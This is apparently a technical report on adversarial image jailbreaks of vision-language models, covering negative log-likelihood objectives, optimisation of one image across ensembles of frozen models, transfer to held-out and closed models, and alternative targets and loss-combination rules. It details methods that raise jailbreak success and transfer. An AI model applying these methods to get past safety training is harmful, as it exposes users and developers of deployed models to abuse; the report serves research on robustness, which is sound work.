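# Negative log-likelihood objectives for universal adversarial images across several frozen models, and their alternatives

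## Vision-language models, adversarial images and attacks that carry over

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chat assistant that can describe a photograph or read a chart, takes an image and text as input and produces text. An adversarial image has pixel values that someone has adjusted by calculation to make a model respond in a way its developers did not intend. If the image makes the model comply with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse, the image is a jailbreak.

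Several research groups have searched for a single image that jailbreaks many VLMs across many different requests. They choose target responses, the texts they want the models to produce, and adjust the image to minimise the negative log-likelihood of those responses, summed over a set of models called the ensemble. Lowering this sum makes the target responses more probable. The groups most want to know whether the image also works on a model that was not used in the search.

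### From pixels to words

A typical VLM has three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, set out compactly. A vision encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns the image x into a series of embeddings, one for each small patch of the picture. An embedding is a vector of numbers by which a model represents something. A connector, the small trained network in the middle, converts each patch embedding into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches in one sequence with the embedded question q, handles them exactly as it handles words, and produces an answer a. With E for the encoder, P for the connector and f for the language model:

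V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

The parts differ enormously in size. In the largest system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. The connector has less than 0.01% of the parameters, yet everything the language model receives from the picture passes through it.

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two main connector designs. A resampler compresses the picture into a fixed number of vectors, 64 in the early VLM Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2. A projection keeps every patch and passes it through one or two simple layers. The LLaVA family of open models uses a projection, as do many later VLMs. Some VLMs fit the three-part scheme less neatly. *Where to Connect?* (2026) distinguishes projector-based models from those built on cross-attention, in which layers of the language model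 retrieve visual information as they run instead of receiving it in their input sequence.

Training recipes also vary. Lee and colleagues used an older approach, training only the connector and keeping the encoder and language model fixed. Developers of most current VLMs update the encoder and language model together. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes another common recipe, which trains the connector alone first and then the connector and language model jointly. Some developers skip the first stage. Two VLMs can therefore start from the same encoder and language model but end up with different mappings from one to the other.

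### Gradients through a frozen model

When developers train a network, they compute how much its error would change if each weight changed slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient, and the developers use it to nudge every weight in the helpful direction. The calculation runs backwards from the output, layer by layer, and it can carry on past the first layer to the pixels themselves. In a frozen model the weights stay fixed while the image changes. Freezing stops the weight updates and leaves the gradient with respect to the image intact. If s is the model's score for a target response, the chain rule of calculus gives

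∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂Z · ∂Z/∂V · ∂V/∂x

with one factor for each part of the VLM.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The encoder computes v = 2x₁ + x₂, the connector computes z = 0.5v, and the language model's score for the response "a cat on a sofa" is s = 4z. The sensitivity of the score to the first pixel is 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4, and to the second 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 therefore raises the score by 0.4, and the same change to the second raises it by 0.2. The weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 4 stay fixed, and they are enough to determine which way to change each pixel. In a real VLM the layers are not linear, so the sensitivities hold only close to the current image and researchers recompute them after every small step.

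The technique predates VLMs and was first used to understand networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes starting from a blank image and adjusting its pixels, with the weights fixed, until an image classifier scores a chosen class highly. The resulting image shows what the classifier associates with that class. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same method to single units inside a network.

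This method suits images better than text. Image data are continuous, so gradient methods apply to them directly, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Text is discrete, so a gradient can only indicate which word substitutions are worth trying. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that existing text attacks were too weak to reliably break language models with safety training, while altered images easily made multimodal models produce harmful output. The same work found adversarial texts by brute force where the text attacks had failed, so the gap partly reflected poor search methods for text.

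### Universality and transfer

An image is universal if it works with many different prompts. It transfers if it works on a held-out model, meaning one the image was not optimised against. Success on a member of the ensemble is not transfer, however large the ensemble, because the search used that model's gradients. Universality and transfer are easy to confuse, partly because the literature has used "universal" for both, but work on image classifiers shows how different they can be. A classifier has no prompt, so in that setting a universal perturbation (a change added to the pixels) is one that works on many different pictures.

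Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched separately for the smallest change to each picture that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, so the changes were not universal. Some of the changes also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data. This surprised the researchers, who thought it natural to expect such precise changes to be accidents of one training run. How often altered images fooled other networks varied widely among six small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Digits altered for one linear classifier made a second, which differed only in how strongly its training penalised large weights, err 87% of the time. Digits altered for that second classifier made a network with two hidden layers err only 2% of the time. Random noise caused error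 rates between 0% and 18% at the lower of the two strengths they tried.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then showed that a single barely visible perturbation could change the label a network predicts for most pictures. They computed one perturbation for each network from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others, where it changed 78% to 94% of the labels, depending on the network. They also tested each network's perturbation on five other networks. The one computed for VGG-19, a standard classifier of the time, changed more than half the labels on every other network, while the one for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such perturbations "doubly universal", which this report calls universal and transferable.

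These figures are too optimistic a guide to VLMs, because both groups counted any wrong or changed label on the second network as a success. Getting a VLM to produce a particular kind of answer in full sentences is much harder than changing a classifier's top label.

Schaeffer and colleagues found adversarial images for VLMs that worked across many prompts on every model attacked, but hardly at all on most other models. Work on classifiers had not led people to expect this combination. With this result, there are real examples of all four combinations of universal or not across inputs and transferable or not to other models.

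| | Little or no effect on held-out models | Works on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| **Made for a single input** | Szegedy and colleagues: digits altered for a linear classifier, 2% errors on a network with two hidden layers | Szegedy and colleagues: digits altered for a linear classifier, 87% errors on a near-twin |
| **Works across many inputs** | Schaeffer and colleagues: image jailbreaks that work with many prompts, but only on the attacked VLMs | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues: VGG-19 perturbation, more than half of labels changed on five other networks |

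### Text suffixes, and doubts about them

The idea that one image might jailbreak many VLMs comes mainly from a 2023 attack on text-only language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of mostly meaningless tokens (words or fragments of words) to append to a request. It uses the gradient to propose token substitutions and keeps the one that most raises the probability of an agreeable answer. Its creators optimised a single suffix over many requests and more than one open model together, and reported that it also worked on closed services including ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Schaeffer and colleagues name GCG as the main inspiration for their work on images.

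A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the transfer claim more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three suffixes on each of three ensembles that had reportedly given some of the best results, then tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much adding a suffix raised the attack success rate, here the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. Some suffixes carried over to some models, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, whose developers had used preference training (learning from comparisons of better and worse answers) for safety. The test was lenient, since it used the same requests the suffixes had been optimised on.

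Optimising on the preference-trained models themselves did not help. Suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. This was partly because the search found weak suffixes. Those optimised directly on the 13-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate on it by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect that could transfer to other models.

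The paper's title uses "universal" to mean success across models. Many of the suffixes were universal in the narrower sense of success across prompts. On models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers, most suffixes also worked on new requests from other subject areas. Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5, saw little transfer to GPT-4, and stressed that they were not claiming that transferable suffixes do not exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a milder title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

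Later studies support that wording. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and measured transfer between prompts ("intra-model") separately from transfer between models ("inter-model"). Both kinds of transfer occurred, but unevenly. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Text suffixes can also transfer between VLMs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. The language models in all these tests are small by current standards,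 with at most 13 billion parameters in Ball and colleagues' case, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

### What keeping weights secret protects

Whether an attack transfers matters because attackers differ in their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, as anyone can when the developer has published the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, like an ordinary user of a commercial service. NIST also describes grey-box cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

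An attacker who can't inspect a model can optimise an image on a surrogate model that is open to inspection, then present it to the closed one. Researchers usually study this with held-out models, whose weights are public but not used in the optimisation, because results on closed services are hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues gave their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 little weight because the operator might already have patched the models against known suffixes, and because outsiders didn't know what filters or hidden instructions surrounded them. An attack on a closed service may fail because the model resisted it or because a filter caught it. An open held-out model removes that ambiguity, but it is only a stand-in for the systems people worry about.

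When a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders cannot compute the gradients that make adversarial images easiest to produce. Attackers can estimate a gradient by querying the model repeatedly, but this takes time and the operator may notice. A transferred image needs no queries to the target before its first use. If it is also universal, one person can compute it once and others can reuse the file with any request, without technical skill. Meade and colleagues made a similar point about text, arguing that reliable transfer would allow attacks on both open and proprietary models to be produced with a fairly small amount of computing.

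If adversarial images transfer from open models to closed ones, keeping weights private would protect a closed model only as far as it differs from the open ones. Open models no longer lag far behind in scale, as the 743-billion-parameter language model in Lee and colleagues' VLM shows. One developer's decision to publish weights would also affect the security of competitors' closed models. If the images do not transfer, private weights are a real barrier to this attack, and the risk is mainly to open models and the people who build products on them.

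## The negative log-likelihood of a target response

The two-pixel example above assumed that a language model gives a target response a single score. Most attacks on VLMs use the logarithm of the response's probability as that score and minimise its negative. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this loss as common in work on VLM robustness, though they note that some papers use other losses.

### From next-token probabilities to a loss

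A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image x, the question q and whatever it has written so far. If the target response y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability that the model writes all of it is a product:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) · p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token:

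L(x) = −log p(y | x, q) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) uses the same formula for GCG, but optimizes a text suffix instead of an image.

Suppose the target is "Happy to help", and that each word is one token.

| Token | Probability, given the earlier tokens | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
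| Happy | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| to | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| help | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole target | 0.171 (product) | 1.77 (sum) |

The first word accounts for about nine tenths of the loss. Once the model has written "Happy", the rest follows almost by itself.

Many papers call this quantity the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares a reference distribution r with the model's prediction p over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

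H(r, p) = −Σᵥ r(v) log p(v)

For a fixed target, r is a one-hot distribution, which gives probability 1 to the target token and 0 to every other token. Every term of the cross-entropy except −log p(yₜ) is then zero, so summing the cross-entropy over the positions gives the NLL. Software often reports the average per token instead of the sum. In the example, the average is 0.59.

The gradient at the model's output is equally simple. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, using the softmax function p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). The derivative of the loss at position t with respect to each logit is then

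∂Lₜ/∂zᵥ = p(v) − r(v)

or the predicted probability minus the one-hot target. Say that at the first position the model gives "Happy" 0.2, "Sorry" 0.7 and all other tokens 0.1 between them. The derivative is −0.8 for "Happy" and +0.7 for "Sorry". A step that lowers the loss therefore raises the score of "Happy" and mainly pushes down its strongest rival. For "to" and "help" the derivatives are only −0.1 and −0.05. The chain rule then carries these values back to the pixels.

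The logarithm gives the search a large gradient at the start, when a model with safety training assigns almost no probability to a compliant answer. If researchers maximised a token's probability p directly, the derivative with respect to its logit would be p(1 − p), which is almost zero when p is near zero. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood is p − 1, which is close to its full strength of −1 for the same token.

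In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern when they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on harmful answers. They used the same loss but changed the weights instead of the input. Both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

### The case for the loss

Researchers want to know whether an image makes the model give a harmful and usable answer. To optimise for that directly, they would have to let the model write its answer, pass the answer to a judge, and work out how the verdict depends on each pixel. But choosing a token is a discrete step, and ordinary gradients do not pass through it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* also points to the computation required, since an answer of n tokens takes n passes through the network. With a fixed target,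 a single pass gives the loss at every token, the calculation from pixels to logits is differentiable, and researchers don't need a judge until the image is finished.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual targets at length but keep the loss for a similar reason. Whether an attack works depends on the model's distribution over complete answers. Estimating that distribution takes many samples, whereas the probability of one fixed beginning can be computed without sampling.

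Developers also use this loss to train language models, both on raw text and on example answers. Training minimises −log p(y | x, q) over the weights, and the attack minimises the same expression over the image, so researchers can reuse existing training code almost unchanged. However, the loss's use in training is only limited support for using it in the attack. Developers who fine-tune on example answers want the model to imitate those answers token by token, whereas an attacker would be equally satisfied with any of a huge number of answers.

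### Why a beginning seemed enough

Zou and colleagues chose as their target an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A harmless equivalent would be "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup". They rejected complete answers because each fits only one request, and because a request usually has many suitable answers, some of which the model gives a higher probability than the chosen one. They expected a model that had begun with such an opening to continue with the content, as if it had entered a different "mode". *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reports the same tendency in models that begin with a harmful opening.

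The target response restates the request to keep the model on that request. According to Zou and colleagues, earlier work on images found that specifying only the first token was often enough. They considered this risky for text, because a suffix could make "Sure" more likely by telling the model to forget the request and do something else.

An opening is also a looser target than a full answer. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that start with it:

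p(opening) = Σ p(opening followed by c), over all continuations c

Raising the left side raises the total for the family of answers, but the formula does not determine which of them gain. That depends on what the model tends to generate next.

Qi and colleagues provided the best evidence that openings matter so much. They found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model opened with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of the harmful requests they tested. The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal. When they started the safety-trained models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose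 from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

The reverse experiment somewhat favors the premise, because the supplied tokens came from harmful answers rather than from an agreeable phrase. The model also recovered in many cases. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as known that safety training in current models is concentrated in the first tokens, but it cites work from 2024 for this.

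### When the model must write the earlier tokens itself

To compute the loss for "help", researchers give the model "Happy to" as if it had already written those words, a method called teacher forcing. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and *Image Hijacks* (2023) both describe using it for images. When the model is in use, nobody supplies the earlier words, so if it opens with "Sorry", it continues from "Sorry".

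The summed loss L nevertheless determines the target's probability exactly, since a model that samples from its unmodified probabilities writes the target with probability e^(−L). If L is below 0.69, the target has a probability above one half, and so does each of its tokens. A model that always picks its most probable token will then write the target in full.

A target response can have a low average loss per token and still be unlikely. For example, if the first token of a 20-token target has probability 0.05 and the other 19 each have probability 0.99, the average loss is 0.16 per token, but the model writes the target only about 4% of the time. The probabilities of the later tokens are conditional on the first token, which the model rarely produces.

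In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) found this pattern in text suffixes that failed against the Llama 2 chat model despite a low loss. The loss was much higher on the first token than on the others, and the model began with a refusal and kept refusing. Giving the first few tokens more weight did not work well as a fix.

They then kept every candidate suffix from the search, whereas GCG keeps only the one with the lowest loss. At least one suffix worked for 77% of the 30 requests, up from 20%. Much of this gain must come from having thousands of attempts per request instead of one, but it also shows that GCG had been discarding working suffixes because their loss was higher. Suffixes with a lower loss were still more likely to work, so the loss was a useful but noisy predictor of success.

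### Good paraphrases raise the loss

An image that usually gets a refusal can have a lower, and therefore better, loss than one that usually gets help. In the earlier "Happy to help" example, the loss is 1.77 and the model has a 70% chance of opening with "Sorry". A different image might make the model open with "Glad" 90% of the time and go on to help. "Happy" would then have a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss would be at least 2.30.

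Researchers had used the same target opening for every model, although models normally begin their responses differently. Llama 3, for example, rarely starts with the word that opens the standard targets. Zhu and colleagues call such targets overconstrained. When they changed the opening to the model's usual one, the search reached a lower loss and the attacks succeeded more often.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem in text models. Attacks optimised for a fixed agreeable opening tended to make the model recite it word for word, while a different objective produced answers closer to the model's ordinary style. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) also object to targeting exact wording in image attacks and use a loss based on meaning instead.

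### A likely opening and a useless answer

The opposite error is a low loss when the attack fails. A model might write "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup" and then stop, or go on to explain how to plant lentils. Zhu and colleagues call these answers incomplete and unfaithful, respectively. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of judging harmful answers, classifies agreement alone as harmless.

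To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard targets on four models and labelled 800 answers by hand. On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and instead wrote the requested opening followed by an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more useless answers, so more than 80% of them still failed.

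A poor search could not explain this result. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target opening directly into the model's answer, which is equivalent to reducing the loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG.

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on an early Gemma model, but the model still completed its response harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent, meaning that improving it does not necessarily make the attack stronger, so even a perfect optimiser could produce a failed attack. They also warn that developers who measure safety with such attacks may greatly overestimate how safe their models are.

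Zhu and colleagues addressed this by choosing better openings for each model and request. The chosen openings were already fairly likely under the model, which tended to follow them with a complete, relevant answer. The table gives attack success rates with the standard opening and with a single chosen one, both when the search could change only a suffix and when it could write the whole prompt.

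| Model attacked | Suffix, standard opening | Suffix, chosen opening | Whole prompt, standard opening | Whole prompt, chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 13.0% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 12.8% | 54.6% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 16.8% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 11.2% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The problem with the standard target is clearest in the Gemma 2 row. Letting the search control the whole prompt cut outright refusals to under 1%, but the success rate fell from 11.2% to 7.4%, and about 82% of the answers were unfaithful. Controlling the whole prompt helped when the target was the chosen opening.

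Zhu and colleagues used the same judge model to select openings and to score the final answers, which could inflate their method's measured performance, but the relative gains persisted under three other judges. Their new objective is still the NLL of a fixed text, so the results are evidence against a poor choice of target more than against the NLL itself. They also tested each attack only on the model it was made for, so the results don't show whether better targets improve transfer to other models.

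### Transfer with a looser target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, took up transfer directly. They argue that a fixed target contains demands that have nothing to do with getting a harmful answer, and that these demands steer the search towards solutions peculiar to one model. Let a be the fixed target and a′ the answer that the model would actually give once jailbroken. Suppose only the first s tokens of a′ are needed to establish that the model is complying. The loss then splits into three parts:

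−log p(a) = (log p(a′) − log p(a)) − Σ log p(a′ᵢ) for i ≤ s − Σ log p(a′ᵢ) for i > s

Only the middle part helps the attack. The part in the outer brackets, which Yang and colleagues call the response pattern constraint, is the extra loss from requiring a when the model is more likely to produce a′. The last part, the token tail constraint, comes from fixing details such as line breaks and bold type after the course of the response is already set.

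They found signs of the first constraint in the loss. On harmless requests, Llama 3's own answers had a loss between 0.04 and 0.24. After a full GCG search, the loss on the standard target remained well above that range, even when the attack had worked.

To remove the response pattern constraint, Yang and colleagues stated the desired opening in the prompt, so that the model's natural answer would match the target. They computed the loss on only the first few tokens to remove the tail. They optimised each attack on one model and tested it on seven others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

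| | Optimised on Llama 3 | Optimised on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked model, standard loss | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| Success on the attacked model, both constraints removed | 85.2% | 77.8% |
| Average over seven held-out models, standard loss | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Held-out average, only the tail removed | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Held-out average, only the response pattern removed | 44.8% | 49.3% |
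| Held-out average, both removed | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Removing the response pattern constraint produced nearly all of the improvement. Dropping the tail helped only after that constraint was removed, and then mainly for attacks made on Llama 3.

It is less clear that the looser loss improves transfer itself. For attacks made on Llama 3, the average success rate on held-out models was 58% of the rate on Llama 3 before the change and 59% after it, so the attacks may have become stronger on all the models. For attacks made on Llama 2, the same ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which is better evidence of a specific effect on transfer. Stating the opening in the prompt is a separate change from loosening the loss, and this explicit instruction could sway a held-out model regardless of what the optimised text contributes.

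Success rates also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Attacks developed on Llama 3 succeeded about 88% of the time on Qwen2 and Vicuna, which have weaker safeguards, but only 21.0% of the time on Llama 2, 13.5% on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to stronger models remains difficult.

### How far the text results apply to images

The success rates from Liao and Sun, Zhu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all come from attacks that change text, not images. Some of the difficulties may matter less for images. An awkward target is a serious obstacle when the search can change only a few tokens, but an image has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values. Schaeffer and colleagues drove the loss down quickly on every VLM they attacked, and as it fell, a judge model rated the answers as more harmful and more useful. They point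 out that building a VLM can weaken the language model's safety training, so the VLMs may have been less likely than Gemma 2 to agree and then give a useless answer.

Their choice of targets partly tests the transfer argument. One of their three datasets used formulaic openings of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced, while the other two used more varied responses with actual content. Images optimised on a single VLM failed to transfer with all three datasets, so stock openings alone cannot explain the failure. But the varied responses still fixed every token, and the comparison does not show whether a loss that accepts paraphrases would have done better.

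## Adding the loss over prompts and models

So far the negative log-likelihood has covered one prompt and one model. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image to work with many prompts on several VLMs at once. They took the probability of each target response under each frozen model, multiplied all of these probabilities together, and minimised minus the logarithm of the product:

L(x) = −log ∏ₙ ∏ₖ pₖ(yₙ | x, qₙ)

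Here qₙ is the nth prompt, yₙ is its target response, and pₖ is the probability under the kth VLM. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss is also

L(x) = Σₙ Σₖ −log pₖ(yₙ | x, qₙ)

Each term in the total is the loss for one prompt on one model, summed over tokens. Dividing the total by the number of models or prompts changes its size but not which image minimizes it. *Mosaic* (2026), which attacks closed VLMs through open surrogates, averages the loss over models.

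Suppose there are two VLMs and two prompts, one asking for a soup recipe and one for a packing list. With a certain image, the target responses have these probabilities:

| | Soup recipe | Packing list |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Model 2** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The four losses are 0.69, 0.22, 0.92 and 0.51, which add up to 2.34. The product of the four probabilities is 0.096, so if each model sampled its answers independently, there would be a 9.6% chance that all four answers matched their targets.

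A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so a high probability on one model cannot make up for a near-zero probability on another. The search also gains little from raising a probability that is already high. Going from 0.9 to 1 lowers the summed loss by only 0.11, whereas going from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers it by 2.30.

The sum still lets a gain on one model offset a loss on another, since doubling one probability exactly cancels halving another. It can also hide isolated failures. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' datasets has 416 training prompts, so an ensemble of eight models gives 3,328 terms. A single response with a probability of 0.0001 would add less than 0.003 to the average loss. Only a total close to zero guarantees that every model gives every target.

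### Four ways to combine models

Researchers could combine the models at other points in the calculation. For example, with one prompt and two models, image A might give the target a probability of 0.9 on model 1 and 0.01 on model 2, while image B gives it 0.1 on both. The table compares four rules for combining the models, where K is the number of models and zₖ denotes the logits of model k. A lower loss is better, and the values are comparable only within a row.

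| Rule | Loss | Image A | Image B | Better image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | −Σₖ log pₖ | 4.71 | 4.61 | B, slightly |
| Average of probabilities | −log[(1/K) Σₖ pₖ] | 0.79 | 2.30 | A, by a wide margin |
| Average of logits | −log of the target's softmax probability under (1/K) Σₖ zₖ | 1.46 | 2.30 | A |
| Worst model only | maxₖ(−log pₖ) | 4.61 | 2.30 | B, by a wide margin |

A target's probability alone does not determine the logits, so the row for logits uses the extra assumption that each model has only one alternative to the target.

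The rules also differ in which model the search works on next. Write gₖ for the gradient of model k's own loss, −log pₖ, with respect to the image. The gradient of the summed loss is simply Σₖ gₖ, so every model has a weight of 1. For averaged probabilities, differentiating the logarithm gives

∇L = −Σₖ ∇pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ = Σₖ (pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ) gₖ

because ∇pₖ = −pₖgₖ. A model's weight is its share of the total probability, which for image A is 0.99 for model 1 and 0.01 for model 2. The worst-model rule gives a weight of 1 to the model with the highest loss and 0 to the rest, and the weights switch abruptly when another model becomes the worst.

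Averaging logits works differently. If p̄ is the softmax of the averaged logits and r is the one-hot target, the derivative of the loss with respect to model k's logit for token v is

∂L/∂zₖ(v) = (p̄(v) − r(v)) / K

The size of the push is the same for every model because it depends on how far the combined prediction is from the target, regardless of how well each model is doing.

The weights on gₖ are only part of the story, because the derivative of each model's own loss at the target's logit has size 1 − pₖ, which is 0.1 for model 1 and 0.99 for model 2. Multiplying by the weights gives each model's share of the total push on the target's logits at image A:

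| Rule | Model 1 (already at 0.9) | Model 2 (still at 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 9% | 91% |
| Average of probabilities | 90% | 10% |
| Average of logits | 50% | 50% |
| Worst model only | 0% | 100% |

Summing the losses focuses the search mostly on the model where the image is failing, while averaging the probabilities focuses it almost entirely on the model that is already close to the target.

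Averaged logits can also misrepresent what the models will do. Suppose "Happy" has a probability of 0.1 on both models. Model 1 gives "Sorry" 0.89 and "Unfortunately" 0.01, and model 2 swaps those two probabilities. After averaging the logits, "Happy" has a probability of 0.35 and is the most likely of the three words, but both models would usually open with a refusal.

For any image, the average of the losses is at least as high as the loss computed from averaged probabilities or averaged logits, because the loss is convex. A low summed loss therefore implies a low loss under those two rules, but not the other way round.

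### Precedents from image classifiers

Combining models to improve transfer is older than VLMs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried to make image classifiers assign a particular wrong label. Images optimised on one classifier received that label from another at most 4% of the time. When they optimised images on the averaged probabilities of four classifiers, a fifth assigned the label between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on which classifier they held out.

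Models in the ensemble did not always give the images the chosen label. VGG-16 did so for 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was a member, while the other members did so for 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues pointed out that their objective provides "no direct supervision" to mislead any individual model. The weights derived above fit this explanation, because averaging probabilities allows the search to lower the loss mainly through the model where the chosen label's probability is easiest to raise. However, the weights may not describe their search exactly, because Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each model with an optimiser that rescales gradients, then added the updates.

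They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose models and training data they did not know. They judged that 18% of the images made with an ensemble received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared three of the four rules. They held out each of four classifiers in turn and attacked the other three with each of three optimisation methods. Averaging logits had the highest success rate on the held-out classifier in all 12 comparisons, and combining losses had the lowest in 11. With their best method, the average success rates over the four held-out classifiers were 78.8% for logits, 75.4% for probabilities and 72.6% for losses.

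The attacks in this comparison were non-targeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. A non-targeted attack raises −log p, where p is the probability a classifier gives the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct label's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Summing the losses therefore gives the most weight to classifiers that the image has already fooled. This may explain why summed losses did poorly, although Dong and colleagues offered a different reason, that logits retain finer detail about each model's output. When the attack aims for a target response, summing the losses gives the most weight to models that have not yet produced it, so the ranking may not carry over to VLMs.

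Work after 2017 also asked what kind of solution the search should find. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, approximated each model's loss near oₖ, the closest image at which that loss is at a minimum:

Lₖ(x) ≈ Lₖ(oₖ) + ½ (x − oₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (x − oₖ)

The matrix Hₖ describes how sharply the loss curves. In one dimension, an image 0.2 away from the minimum has an extra loss of 0.2 if the curvature is 10, and of 2 if the curvature is 100. An image should therefore transfer better if it lies close to every model's minimum and the loss around it is flat. Chen and colleagues called such a point a common weakness. They search for flat regions and encourage the models' gradients to point in similar directions.

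They compared it with combined losses on object detectors, which locate things in a picture. They optimised one patch to hide objects in many pictures, using two detectors, and tested it on eight, including those two. The six held-out detectors give the following averages, where lower precision means a stronger attack:

| Patch | Average precision on six held-out detectors |
|---|---|
| Made with YOLOv3 alone | 54.9% |
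| Made with YOLOv5 alone | 41.1% |
| Made with both, losses combined | 37.4% |
| Made with both, common-weakness method | 12.4% |

Combining the losses worked only slightly better than using YOLOv5 alone, while changing how the search used the same two models gave a large improvement. An ensemble can therefore contain useful information that a plain combination of losses misses. However, the test used two closely related detectors and a simple goal, so it does not show that the method would make an image jailbreak transfer.

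Chen and colleagues credit the averaging of losses to Liu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues' formula averages probabilities, which ranks images A and B in the opposite order. Averaging logits has remained a standard choice for classifiers, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses it while searching for flat regions.

### Why language models favour adding losses

The classifiers in these studies choose from the same list of 1,000 labels, so researchers can average their predictions label by label. Language models have different vocabularies and tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One model might receive "Happy to help" as three tokens and another as five. The second token may then be a different piece of text in each model, and the models have no common list of tokens over which to average.

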